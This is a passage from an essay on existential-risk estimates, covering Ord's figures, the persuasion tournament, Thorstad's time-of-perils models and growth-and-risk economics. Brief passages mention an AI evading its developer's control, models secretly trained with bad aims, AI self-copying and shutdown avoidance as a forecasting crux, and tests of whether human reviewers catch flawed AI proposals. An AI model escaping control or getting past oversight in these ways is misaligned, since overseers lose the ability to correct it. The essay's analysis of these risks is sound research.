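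Sceptics would have good reason to change their minds if an AI system kept itself running outside its developer's control for months while people tried to stop it. They should also take notice if independent teams found the same acceleration at several companies, on work without clear answers, and let others inspect the data. Anthropic has a reason not to open its data to inspection. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish told critics of the redactions that publishing what drives the acceleration could show others how to go faster. As with engineered germs, outsiders have to trust people who have seen evidence that outsiders aren't allowed to see.

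People who fear loss of control should worry less if AI progress slowed even as companies automated more of the research, since that would suggest that *r* is below 1 or that some other obstacle is stronger than it looks. The second step of the argument would also be much weaker if tests became good enough for researchers to reliably identify models that others had secretly trained to have bad aims.

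Pistillo and colleagues suggest a cheaper experiment, in which companies could slip deliberately flawed proposals in among those that AI agents submit for human approval, and publish how many the reviewers reject. If the reviewers caught nearly all of them, the fear that people will rubber-stamp AI proposals would look exaggerated. If they approved most of them, having a person make the final decision would offer little protection.

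## Whether the published probabilities deserve belief

Nobody can measure the chance that AI or an engineered germ will end humanity, but people publish estimates of it. These estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions.

Rees and Ord each gave a personal judgement, and the 2008 Oxford conference survey was informal. AI Impacts, a research group, polled 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 and a smaller study of AI in 2023. Both projects compared experts with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on short-range questions.

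| Who and when | Event | Period | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rees, 2003 | Severe setback to civilisation, not extinction | This century | 50% | Personal judgement |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Human extinction | By 2100 | 19% (median) | Informal survey |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | 1 in 6 | Personal judgement |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Human extinction | By 2100 | 6% (median) | Months of debate |
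| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | By 2100 | 1% (median) | Months of debate |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, caused by AI | Next 100 years | 5% (median) | Survey |
| AI study, concerned group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 20% (median) | Eight weeks of debate |
| AI study, sceptical group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.12% (median) | Eight weeks of debate |

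The 2008 survey looks less credible now than it did then. Its median estimate of the risk of extinction from nanotechnology weapons was 5%, the same as for superintelligent AI, but nobody has built such weapons.

### How Ord reached one in six

Ord's total comes from separate estimates for each cause.

| Cause | Chance of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI that doesn't share human values | 1 in 10 |
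| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made dangers nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war, climate change and other harm to the environment | 1 in 1,000 for each of the three |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars together | 1 in 10,000 |

If the causes are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is about 82%. That leaves a risk of 18%, or 1 in 5.6, which Ord rounds to 1 in 6.

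Ord reached the AI figure by starting from the view, common among experts, that there was about an even chance of machines outperforming people at almost everything within a century. His estimate of 1 in 10 then implies that such machines would have about a 1 in 5 chance of causing an existential catastrophe. No data determine the 1 in 5 figure. If it were 1 in 50, the AI risk would be 1% and Ord's total for all risks would fall below 10%. The entries for unforeseen and other dangers together come to about 5%, more than engineered pandemics, though nobody can study the unforeseen ones.

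*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning not to take his numbers as "completely objective", but raises the concern that readers will anchor on them anyway. His estimates also allow for people recognizing the danger and responding to it. Without that response, he would put the total risk at about one in three.

Toby Ord reassessed four existential risks in a February 2024 talk, *The precipice revisited*. He thought climate risk had fallen along with forecasts of extreme warming, and that nuclear risk had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine. The last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads was also due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction had pulled out. He saw large changes in the risks from pandemics and AI, but no clear direction.

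One of his reassuring points about AI was that language models, unlike earlier game-playing systems, were not inherently agents. He expected people to turn them into agents, and companies now run them that way, including the models that attacked Hugging Face.

Ord gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much. With that rounding, 1 in 1,000 covers everything from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 300, so a pandemic, a European war and the release of ChatGPT could all happen without changing any of his four figures. Such rounding is reasonable for a rough estimate, but it means that hardly any event short of a catastrophe could prove one of the figures wrong.

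### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an attempt to do better than one person's judgement. It brought together 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who helped to run it, describes the four stages:

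1. Everyone made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed them with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that the two groups had to argue with each other.
4. Each team read what the other teams had written.

People could revise their numbers at every stage, and had to explain them.

Forecasts about 2100 cannot be scored for decades, so the organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, for predicting other participants' answers, and for writing persuasive explanations. Participants typically spent dozens of hours taking part, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a report by the economist Matt Clancy.

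| Outcome by 2100 | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of humanity dies within five years, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| 10% of humanity dies within five years, caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | 0.004% |

(For AI and nuclear war, the experts are those in that field.)

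The two groups agreed almost exactly on natural disasters, where forecasters have a base rate, so the experts were not gloomier about everything. The groups' figure for natural disasters is below all the upper bounds implied by how long humans have survived.

For AI, the table also suggests that the experts and superforecasters disagreed mostly about whether a catastrophe would happen at all. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction, which is about 1 in 4 for the experts and about 1 in 5 for the superforecasters.

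The superforecasters put extinction from engineered germs at 0.01%, about a seventh of their figure for nuclear war. Ord ranks the two the other way round, with engineered pandemics 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war. Some of this gap may arise because he also counts a collapse without recovery. The superforecasters still gave a 4% chance that an engineered germ would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100, so their figures imply that about 1 in 400 such disasters would kill everyone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had assumed 1 in 10,000 for pandemics that begin with research.

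The debate changed very few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, since nobody could embarrass them over a wrong forecast for 2100. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

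Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also blamed the format. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The institute also found that people who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This is weaker support for the low estimates than it looks, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Someone with typical views can therefore predict others' answers well without any special knowledge of the risk.

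### Eight more weeks on AI

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, according to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The eleven concerned participants were all experts, referred by effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder that paid for the study.

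This time participants debated by video call as well as in writing. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that something other than the study's arguments had changed their views. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain their disagreement well.

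The participants then looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger says that the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. If they are consistent, its not happening should lower their estimate only to

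(0.1% − 0.01 × 1%) ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.09%

The sceptics expected to learn almost nothing from the crux because they were nearly sure of its outcome. The institute calculated that one of its best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

Despite the gap between their headline numbers, the two sides gave similar answers to some other questions. Both put the chance of AI outperforming people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at about 90%. The concerned group saw a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. But the concerned group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

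The thousand-year question also covered disasters milder than extinction, so the answers to it don't establish that the sceptics and the concerned group disagreed only about timing. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the precedent of the large mammals that died out after people reached their continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps. One reader attributed this to the dispute itself rather than to temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record.

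### What happened to the short-range forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI had advanced much faster than either group expected.

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
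| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results were not independent, since the same rapid progress lay behind all of them. If they had been, the whole set would have been about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. Any one result is only two to four times as likely under the experts' probabilities, and the correct factor for the whole set is somewhere between that and 65.

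The experts did worse than the superforecasters on clean technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had predicted $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 million by the experts and 0.32 million by the superforecasters. On these questions, at least, the experts consistently expected more technological progress than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

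Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend, though taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen, which favors a rule that always predicts no change.

The institute found no significant correlation between the accuracy of people's short-range forecasts and their estimates of risk by 2100. This is disappointing but not surprising, because predicting how fast AI test scores will rise takes a different skill from predicting whether a capable AI would turn on people or whether governments would step in.

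Still, the errors about AI have some bearing on the forecasts for 2100. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that they more than doubled their 0.38% estimate of AI extinction risk when they assumed human-level AI would arrive by 2070. So by their own reasoning, superforecasters who now expect AI sooner should be more worried, though probably still less than the experts were. All these forecasts also date from October 2022 or earlier, before ChatGPT came out that November.

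Other skilled forecasters disagree with the superforecasters. According to a comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 13 members of Samotsvety, a small forecasting group with a strong record, gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. That is about 66 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction from AI, although a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone.

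### Forecasts that nobody can score

People who forecast human extinction can't learn from their mistakes as weather forecasters do. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. If it survives to 2100, the result will be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. The experts gave survival a 94% chance and the superforecasters 99%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 ÷ 0.94, or about 1.05 to 1.

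The organisers knew about this difficulty. A few months before the tournament opened, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that such contests are poorly suited to the subject because feedback is slow and good short-term stand-ins for distant outcomes are hard to find. Karger told 80,000 Hours that there is very little research on whether anyone can distinguish a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

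The wording of a question can also change the answer. When the institute surveyed the public, asking about extinction in odds ("1 in ...") instead of percentages lowered the estimates by a factor of about a million. Some of the drop may come from the examples printed beside the question, which differed between the versions. An institute employee expected experts and superforecasters to be less easily swayed, but nobody had tested that.

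Experts' estimates can have similar problems. AI Impacts asked different researchers slightly different questions. The median estimate was 5% for AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment, and 10% for the same outcome happening because people could not control AI. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because losing control is only one way for AI to cause that outcome.

Karger found that earlier writers had used "AI risk" vaguely, for anything from people being annoyed by AI to everyone dying. The tournament's organisers spent about six months writing definitions, and the one for an AI catastrophe ran to three pages. These definitions make it harder to dismiss the remaining disagreement as a misunderstanding.

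### Who is asked, and whose values count

About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already fear extinction are more likely to study it for a living and to volunteer for months of argument about it, which could have raised the experts' estimates. The estimates could also be too low, since Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy to take part.

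Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at existential-risk institutes in Oxford and Cambridge. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that a single school of thought, which they called the "techno-utopian approach", dominates the field. Its members tend to think that the far future matters enormously, that more happy lives are better than fewer, and that humanity should use technology to outgrow its present limits.

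Cremer and Kemp thought these values had become part of the definition of the risk. Bostrom regards permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, but many people would call it a success if humanity lived contentedly for ever with modest technology. A probability of "existential catastrophe" therefore depends partly on what its author hopes for. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction separately from its ethics, to draw on a wider range of methods and people, and to give the public a say in which risks humanity takes.

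Their criticism applies more to Ord's total than to the tournament's numbers, because the tournament asked about deaths, and whether a germ kills everyone doesn't depend on anybody's values. The school's influence on who gets funded and which dangers researchers study is harder to rule out, and the way the 2023 study recruited its concerned group illustrates the problem.

But the superforecasters, few of whom had such ties, also gave AI the highest extinction risk of the causes in the table. A more representative panel would have a better claim to decide which risks are acceptable, but it would not necessarily estimate them more accurately, since the public's answers changed so much when the format changed.

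### The number hidden in every decision

Karger argues for giving a number even when the evidence is this poor, because people who make decisions rely on forecasts whether they state them or not. A government that spends nothing on a danger is acting as if the danger were too small to be worth the money. If it states a figure, critics can at least argue with it.

Clancy's report uses stated probabilities to help decide whether faster science is worth having if it also brings dangerous biotechnology sooner. In his preferred model, the benefits outweigh the harms unless the dangerous period adds more than about 0.12 percentage points to everyone's yearly chance of dying. He thinks the tournament's forecasts imply an addition of between 0.002 and 0.04 percentage points. The top of that range is twenty times the bottom, but the whole range is below the threshold, so the disagreement doesn't affect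 the decision.

His model applies only if science doesn't change the chance of extinction, and he considers separately the possibility that it does. He calls the tournament's estimates the best available but notes that only 14 of its experts worked on biosecurity.

When a probability is given as a single number, people can forget how weak the support for it is. Many have cited Ord's table, which, as Karger points out, gives one philosopher's opinion on several subjects outside his own field. A range, with the reasons for each end, would mislead fewer people.

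### What a hundredfold disagreement means

The two groups in the 2023 study ended with estimates of 20% and 0.12%, the first about 167 times the second. At least one estimate must be badly wrong, and both could be. The true probability may not lie between them.

Averaging the two figures doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends largely on the method chosen. The ordinary average is about 10%. The geometric mean, which treats a tenfold difference the same whether the probabilities are large or small, is about 1.5%.

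Comparisons within each group are more informative. In the tournament, the superforecasters thought extinction by 2100 from any cause was about 250 times as likely as extinction from natural causes alone, and the experts' ratio was 1,500. So the two groups disagreed sharply about the size of the danger but agreed that most of it comes from human activity. Their agreement is evidence of informed opinion rather than a measurement of the risk, and both groups could be making the same mistake.

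How much the disagreement matters depends on the cost of acting. Suppose a programme would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a hundredth of its present value, and that such a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. The programme would save 96,000 lives on average by the sceptics' estimate and 16 million by the concerned group's. If it cost $100 billion, that would be about $1 million per life by the sceptics' estimate and $6,000 by the concerned group's. American regulators routinely accept costs of over $10 million per life saved, so both groups should support the programme. If it cost $10 trillion, the figures would be about $100 million and $600,000, and the groups would have good reason to disagree about whether to support it.

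## Whether a dangerous period would end

Thorstad argues that people who blame technology for very high existential risk this century have to explain why more technology wouldn't make the future worse. People will go on inventing things, and later inventions will probably be more powerful than today's. If technology is what makes this century so dangerous, future centuries will probably be at least as dangerous, unless there is some reason for the danger to pass.

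Whether a dangerous period would end also affects how much is at stake now. Humanity can expect the billion-year future that Parfit had in mind only if the risk falls almost to zero.

### If the danger never passes

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad starts with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity gets the value of this century only if it survives it, the value of the next only if it survives both, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

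*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, compared with 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose people can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* but can't affect later centuries. The chance of surviving this century goes up by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself and *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything afterwards, which add up to *v*/*r*. So the cut is worth

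*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut prevents more of it, but humanity has a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even eliminating it is worth only one century.

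Thorstad tries several changes to the model, and most of them don't help the pessimist much. If the risk were 20% per century and people could cut it by 10% in every future century at once, the benefit would be only 0.56*v*. Allowing later centuries to be better than this one helps more. If the value of a century grows with the square of the time elapsed, a 10% cut this century is worth 4.5*v* at a risk of 20% and about 50,000*v* at a risk of 0.2%, so an optimist about risk has a stronger case than a pessimist for calling the cut enormously valuable.

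These results depend on how fast value grows. If humanity spread across the galaxy within a few centuries, one later century might be worth millions of times as much as the present one, and even a short future would be worth a great deal. Thorstad advises caution about such models, partly because demographers expect the world's population to shrink.

### If it does

The time of perils hypothesis offers the pessimist a better way out. Suppose the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries and then drops to a much lower level, *q*, for good. A cut of *f* in this century's risk is then worth

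*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*

The first part, the benefit during the dangerous period, cannot exceed *v*. The second part is the benefit from a better chance of reaching safety, and it can be very large.

For example, take a 10% cut when the risk is 20%, the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1% per century. The first part is 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036*v* and the second is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999 = 15.98*v*, for a total of about 16*v*. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the second part shrinks to 0.29*v* and the total to 0.4*v*.

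| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 27*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 1 in 10 million | 160,000*v* | 82,000*v* | 27,000*v* | 2,900*v* | 3.7*v* |

(Thorstad's text gives 160*v* for two centuries followed by a risk of 0.1%, but his own table and formula give 16*v*. The last row isn't in his table. It uses the risk at which humanity would last another billion years on average.)

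The dangerous period has to be short for humanity to have a good chance of surviving it. At a 20% risk per century, the chance of surviving two centuries is 64%, but the chance of surviving 20 centuries is about 1%. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% daily chance of death for a weekend with someone who faces it for a year. The first person should try hard to survive, while the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time they have.

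The later risk has to be tiny because it determines how long the safe period lasts. A risk of 0.1% per century would give humanity only about another 100,000 years on average. A very low later risk can partly make up for a long dangerous period, as the last row of the table shows. Lower risk during the dangerous period can also help make up for its length, since humanity is more likely to survive ten centuries at 2% each (82%) than two centuries at 20% each (64%).

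None of this shows that preventing extinction is unimportant. An extinction disaster today would kill 8 billion people, and Thorstad accepts that some precautions may be worth their cost for the sake of those people alone.

### Growing wiser

Sagan hoped that humanity would become wise enough to handle its power. Ord describes humanity as a collective agent still in its infancy, which may acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. Thorstad quotes a more cautious version from Bostrom, who wrote that an optimist could expect the "sanity level" of humanity to rise this century.

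Thorstad complains that these accounts lack detail, and looks at what some of the virtues could achieve. A country with 5% of the world's people would already suffer 5% of the deaths in a global disaster, so joining a world state would give its government at most 20 times as much reason to prevent one. But cutting the risk from 20% per century to 0.1% is a 200-fold reduction, and cutting it to 1 in 10 million is a two-million-fold reduction. As for patience, some countries have appointed commissioners or set up citizens' assemblies to speak for future generations, but voters might well reject a government much more patient than they are.

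The calculation about unity measures how much more a government would care, not how much the risk would fall. In an arms race, each side may run a large risk because stopping alone would be dangerous. A reliable agreement would remove that reason even if neither side cared any more about humanity, so it might cut the risk from the race by a factor of far more than 20. It would do much less to reduce the risk from an honest mistake in a laboratory. The agreement would also have to last, and neither Sagan nor Ord explains what would keep it in force for thousands of years.

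### Settling other planets

Sagan also thought that every surviving civilisation would have to travel into space, because a single disaster can kill a species that lives on one planet. Settling other planets would protect well against natural risks, since large asteroids are very unlikely to hit both Earth and Mars in the same century. But natural risks make up less than 0.1% of Ord's estimate of the total risk, so removing them would barely reduce it.

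Thorstad doubts that a few colonies would protect against the dangers pessimists fear most. A superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth could probably reach Mars, and so could people who wanted to spread a germ there. Colonies around distant stars would have years of warning but would take many millennia to build. Some writers also think settling space would make war more likely.

A settlement on Mars would have some protection against disease from Earth. The journey takes months, so most infections would show themselves on the way, and people there would already live in sealed buildings. But adding settlements doesn't reduce the risk from dangers that could destroy all of them at once. If each of five settlements had an independent 20% chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all five would be about 0.03%. If there were also a 5% chance of something that could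 destroy them all together, such as a hostile AI, the total risk would be at least 5%, however many settlements people built.

### Better defences

Carl Shulman's forecast that existential risk will approach zero was a reply to Thorstad. Besides sterilisation, space settlement and AI that enforces treaties, he expected:

- technology that lets countries outside a nuclear war survive its effects on the climate
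- small, local supply chains that can recover after a disruption
- well-controlled AI systems that block hostile ones

His list describes what a safe civilisation might have. It is less useful for judging whether humanity will get these things before it needs them, and nobody can design a defence against an unforeseen invention. Several items also depend on AI, which is itself one of the greatest dangers, so they may arrive only after it does.

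His argument from uncertainty is stronger. He thought humanity had a better than even chance of reaching a lasting safe state. Suppose the chance is exactly even. If humanity reaches safety, the risk per century falls to 1 in 10 million after two centuries; otherwise it stays at 20% forever. The 10% cut is then worth about half of 160,000*v*, or 80,000*v*. If the chance of reaching safety were only 1%, the cut would still be worth 1,600*v*.

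To avoid this conclusion, Thorstad would have to be nearly certain that a safe state is out of reach. He argues that the reasons people give for expecting one are weak, but that doesn't justify near certainty that it won't happen. The calculation would become suspect if the chance were as low as one in a billion, because a remote possibility of an immense future would then determine the whole result. Shulman's own estimate is far higher than that.

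Long survival would also be evidence that the risk is low. Someone who now thinks a risk of 20% per century and a risk of 0.1% per century are equally likely should be about 90% sure of the lower figure if humanity survives another ten centuries. People alive in the year 3000 would therefore have good reason to estimate a lower risk than we do, even if nothing about the world had changed.

### A well-controlled AI

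Thorstad mentions in a footnote that AI might end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage existential risks. He takes this idea from Bostrom but doesn't evaluate it, because it raises too many difficult questions for one paper. That is reasonable, but many pessimists rely on AI more than on anything else to end the period, and his objections to the claims that wisdom, wealth or space would end it don't apply to AI.

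AI has two advantages over other ways of ending the dangerous period. It might arrive within decades, which would keep the period short, and it might provide the policing and global enforcement that Bostrom thinks the world lacks.

But people would first have to learn to control AI, which is already the largest single risk in Ord's table. Even if they succeeded, a system that could enforce a treaty for a billion years could also enforce a dictator's orders for that long, and a permanent dictatorship would itself be an existential catastrophe. Designers could try to divide the power among several systems that check one another, but this would bring back some of the rivalry that a single authority was supposed to end. AI might make the dangerous period very short, but it is hard to say how likely that period is to end well.

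### Becoming rich enough to buy safety

As a country industrialises, its pollution often rises and then falls once people are rich enough to care more about clean air than about extra goods. Economists call this an environmental Kuznets curve. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019) proposed that existential risk might follow the same path, because an extra dollar matters less to people who are already rich, and they have more to lose by dying. Works in Progress' *Securing posterity* points out that people will now sacrifice much more to prevent deaths than they would have a hundred years ago.

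Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has three objections:

- In Aschenbrenner's early model consumption drives the risk, while pessimists blame technology. Buying fewer goods wouldn't make a virus harder to build.
- Research on safety can be dangerous too. A machine that can push asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it.
- The model assumes that societies spend sensibly on safety. Each country would rather leave the cost to others, and politicians care about the next election.

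Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell later rebuilt the model. In the version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, the risk rises directly with the level of technology, *A*. Society consumes a share *x* of what it could produce and gives up the rest for safety, by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning profitable but dangerous processes. The yearly risk is

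*k* × *A*^α × *x*^β

Here *k* is a constant, α sets how quickly technology adds danger, and β sets how well sacrifices reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, so a society that kept its consumption fixed and spent all further growth on safety could reduce the risk. If β were smaller than α, only a collapse in consumption could save the society.

The outcome also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If it loses value fast enough, society sacrifices more and more for safety, and the risk falls quickly enough for humanity to have a chance of lasting indefinitely. If it doesn't, a catastrophe is certain in the end. Economists usually estimate that it does lose value fast enough.

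In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, the risk is about 0.1% a year today, peaks around 2050 and then declines, giving humanity about a 65% chance of escaping human-made catastrophe for ever. But their formula implies that in the long run the risk falls by only 0.4% a year, so it would halve about every 170 years. At that rate it would take roughly seven centuries after the peak to fall to 1% per century. That is a long dangerous period by Thorstad's standard, but because the danger keeps shrinking, the total risk of 35% is about the same as that of two centuries at 20% per century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the numbers to make the graph clear, so these figures aren't a forecast.

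Technology now drives the risk in the new model, which addresses Thorstad's first objection. His second objection is still a reason to doubt that β is larger than α, because it may be impossible at the time to buy any defence against an engineered germ or a hostile AI.

His third objection is the most serious. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that bad policy could reduce or reverse their result, and cite work in which Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that present policy is far from the best. They also cite Ord's estimate that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, around a millionth of its income. They think this figure leaves out most of the relevant cost, such as income lost through regulation. Wealth may not help much with rivalry either, since the United States was the world's richest country when it built its largest nuclear arsenal.

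*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a further danger that is specific to AI. If an AI system's values become fixed before anyone understands the risk, people may never get to spend their wealth on reducing it.

### Why going faster can be safer

How growth affects total risk depends on the kind of risk. State risk accumulates for as long as humanity remains in a particular state of technology, as the risk of nuclear war does while countries keep nuclear weapons. Transition risk occurs once, when a new technology is introduced. An example is the possibility, feared in 1945, that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

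Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of technology that carries a state risk of 0.1% a year. If this takes 200 years, the total risk is 18%. If faster growth gets humanity through in 100 years, the total is 9.5%. If the danger comes instead from ten inventions, each with a one-off risk of 1%, the total is 9.6% whether people make them over 200 years or 100.

The safest rate of growth is usually above zero. In the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object that earlier economists treated stopping growth as perfectly safe. If the world already has dangerous technology, stopping growth means living with the risk until it eventually leads to catastrophe. Growth can bring technical solutions sooner and make people more willing to pay for safety.

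Speed has a cost if inventions are more dangerous when many arrive at once, perhaps because regulators can't keep up. Take a simple case in which the risk from each invention is proportional to the speed of progress. If *g* is the speed compared with today's, and *s* and *t* are the total state risk and transition risk at today's speed, the combined risk is roughly

*s*/*g* + *t* × *g*

If *s* and *t* are both 10%, today's speed is the safest. If *s* is 2.5% and *t* is 10%, halving the speed cuts the total from 12.5% to 10%. If *s* is 10% and *t* is 2.5%, doubling the speed does the same. As *g* approaches zero, *s*/*g* grows without limit, so very slow growth is never the safest choice when there is any state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach the same conclusion for a wider range of cases, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

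However, their conclusion is about the whole future, and it can be wrong for the next hundred years. Suppose the world now faces a 0.01% risk of catastrophe each year, and that going further means a 30% risk of catastrophe, then complete safety if the world survives. Stopping carries a risk of only 1% over the next century, and the total would take more than 3,500 years to reach 30%. Someone who cares mainly about their grandchildren would therefore stop, while someone who cares about the next billion years would go on.

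A contributor to the online discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* similarly argues that if the risk is low now and would become very high with human-level AI, it may be better not to develop it. The contributor also suggests a third option, spending more on safety while continuing to grow, so that the risk peaks at a lower level. If this is possible, it is better than either stopping or rushing.

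### When faster growth raises the risk

Growth reduces state risk in these models only if safety also comes sooner. Suppose a new weapon carries a risk of 1% a year until governments agree on how to control it, which will take 20 years.

| | Weapon arrives | Controls arrive | Total risk before controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present speed | In 15 years | In 20 years | 4.9% |
| Research twice as fast, diplomacy unchanged | In 7.5 years | In 20 years | 11.8% |
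| Both twice as fast | In 7.5 years | In 10 years | 2.5% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a mathematical example of the same problem, in which speeding up technology alone turns a fair chance of survival into certain catastrophe. Faster research would probably bring vaccines sooner, but it is much less clear that it would help governments negotiate treaties or set up competent inspectors, and those may matter more for some technologies.

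Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result therefore applies to a general speed-up, in which everything that affects the risk moves forward together. Real growth is uneven, and if cheap DNA synthesis arrives ten years early while cheap germ detectors arrive on time, the risk goes up. Bostrom's advice to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones is compatible with the model, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that following it may well do more good than changing the overall pace.

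### The calls to slow AI

Some readers have taken *Existential Risk and Growth* as an argument against slowing AI. *AI acceleration* in Faster, please! concludes that "slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all", and 2PM extends the argument to technological pauses in general. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their work is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, and they favour well-targeted precautions that cost the rest of the economy little. Faster, please! also mentions the economist Chad Jones's more cautious finding that people who care a lot about risk should be very careful about speeding up AI for economic gain alone.

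The growth argument is right that delaying AI can add risk. If AI would help to end other dangers, each year without it is another year of exposure to them. This added risk is largest if AI would remove every other existential risk on the day it arrived. Even then, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than the total of all the other risks over that year.

| Whose estimates | Risk from AI | All other existential risks, per year | Cut in AI risk needed to justify a year's delay |
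|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 10% over the next 100 years | 0.09% | About 1% of its present value |
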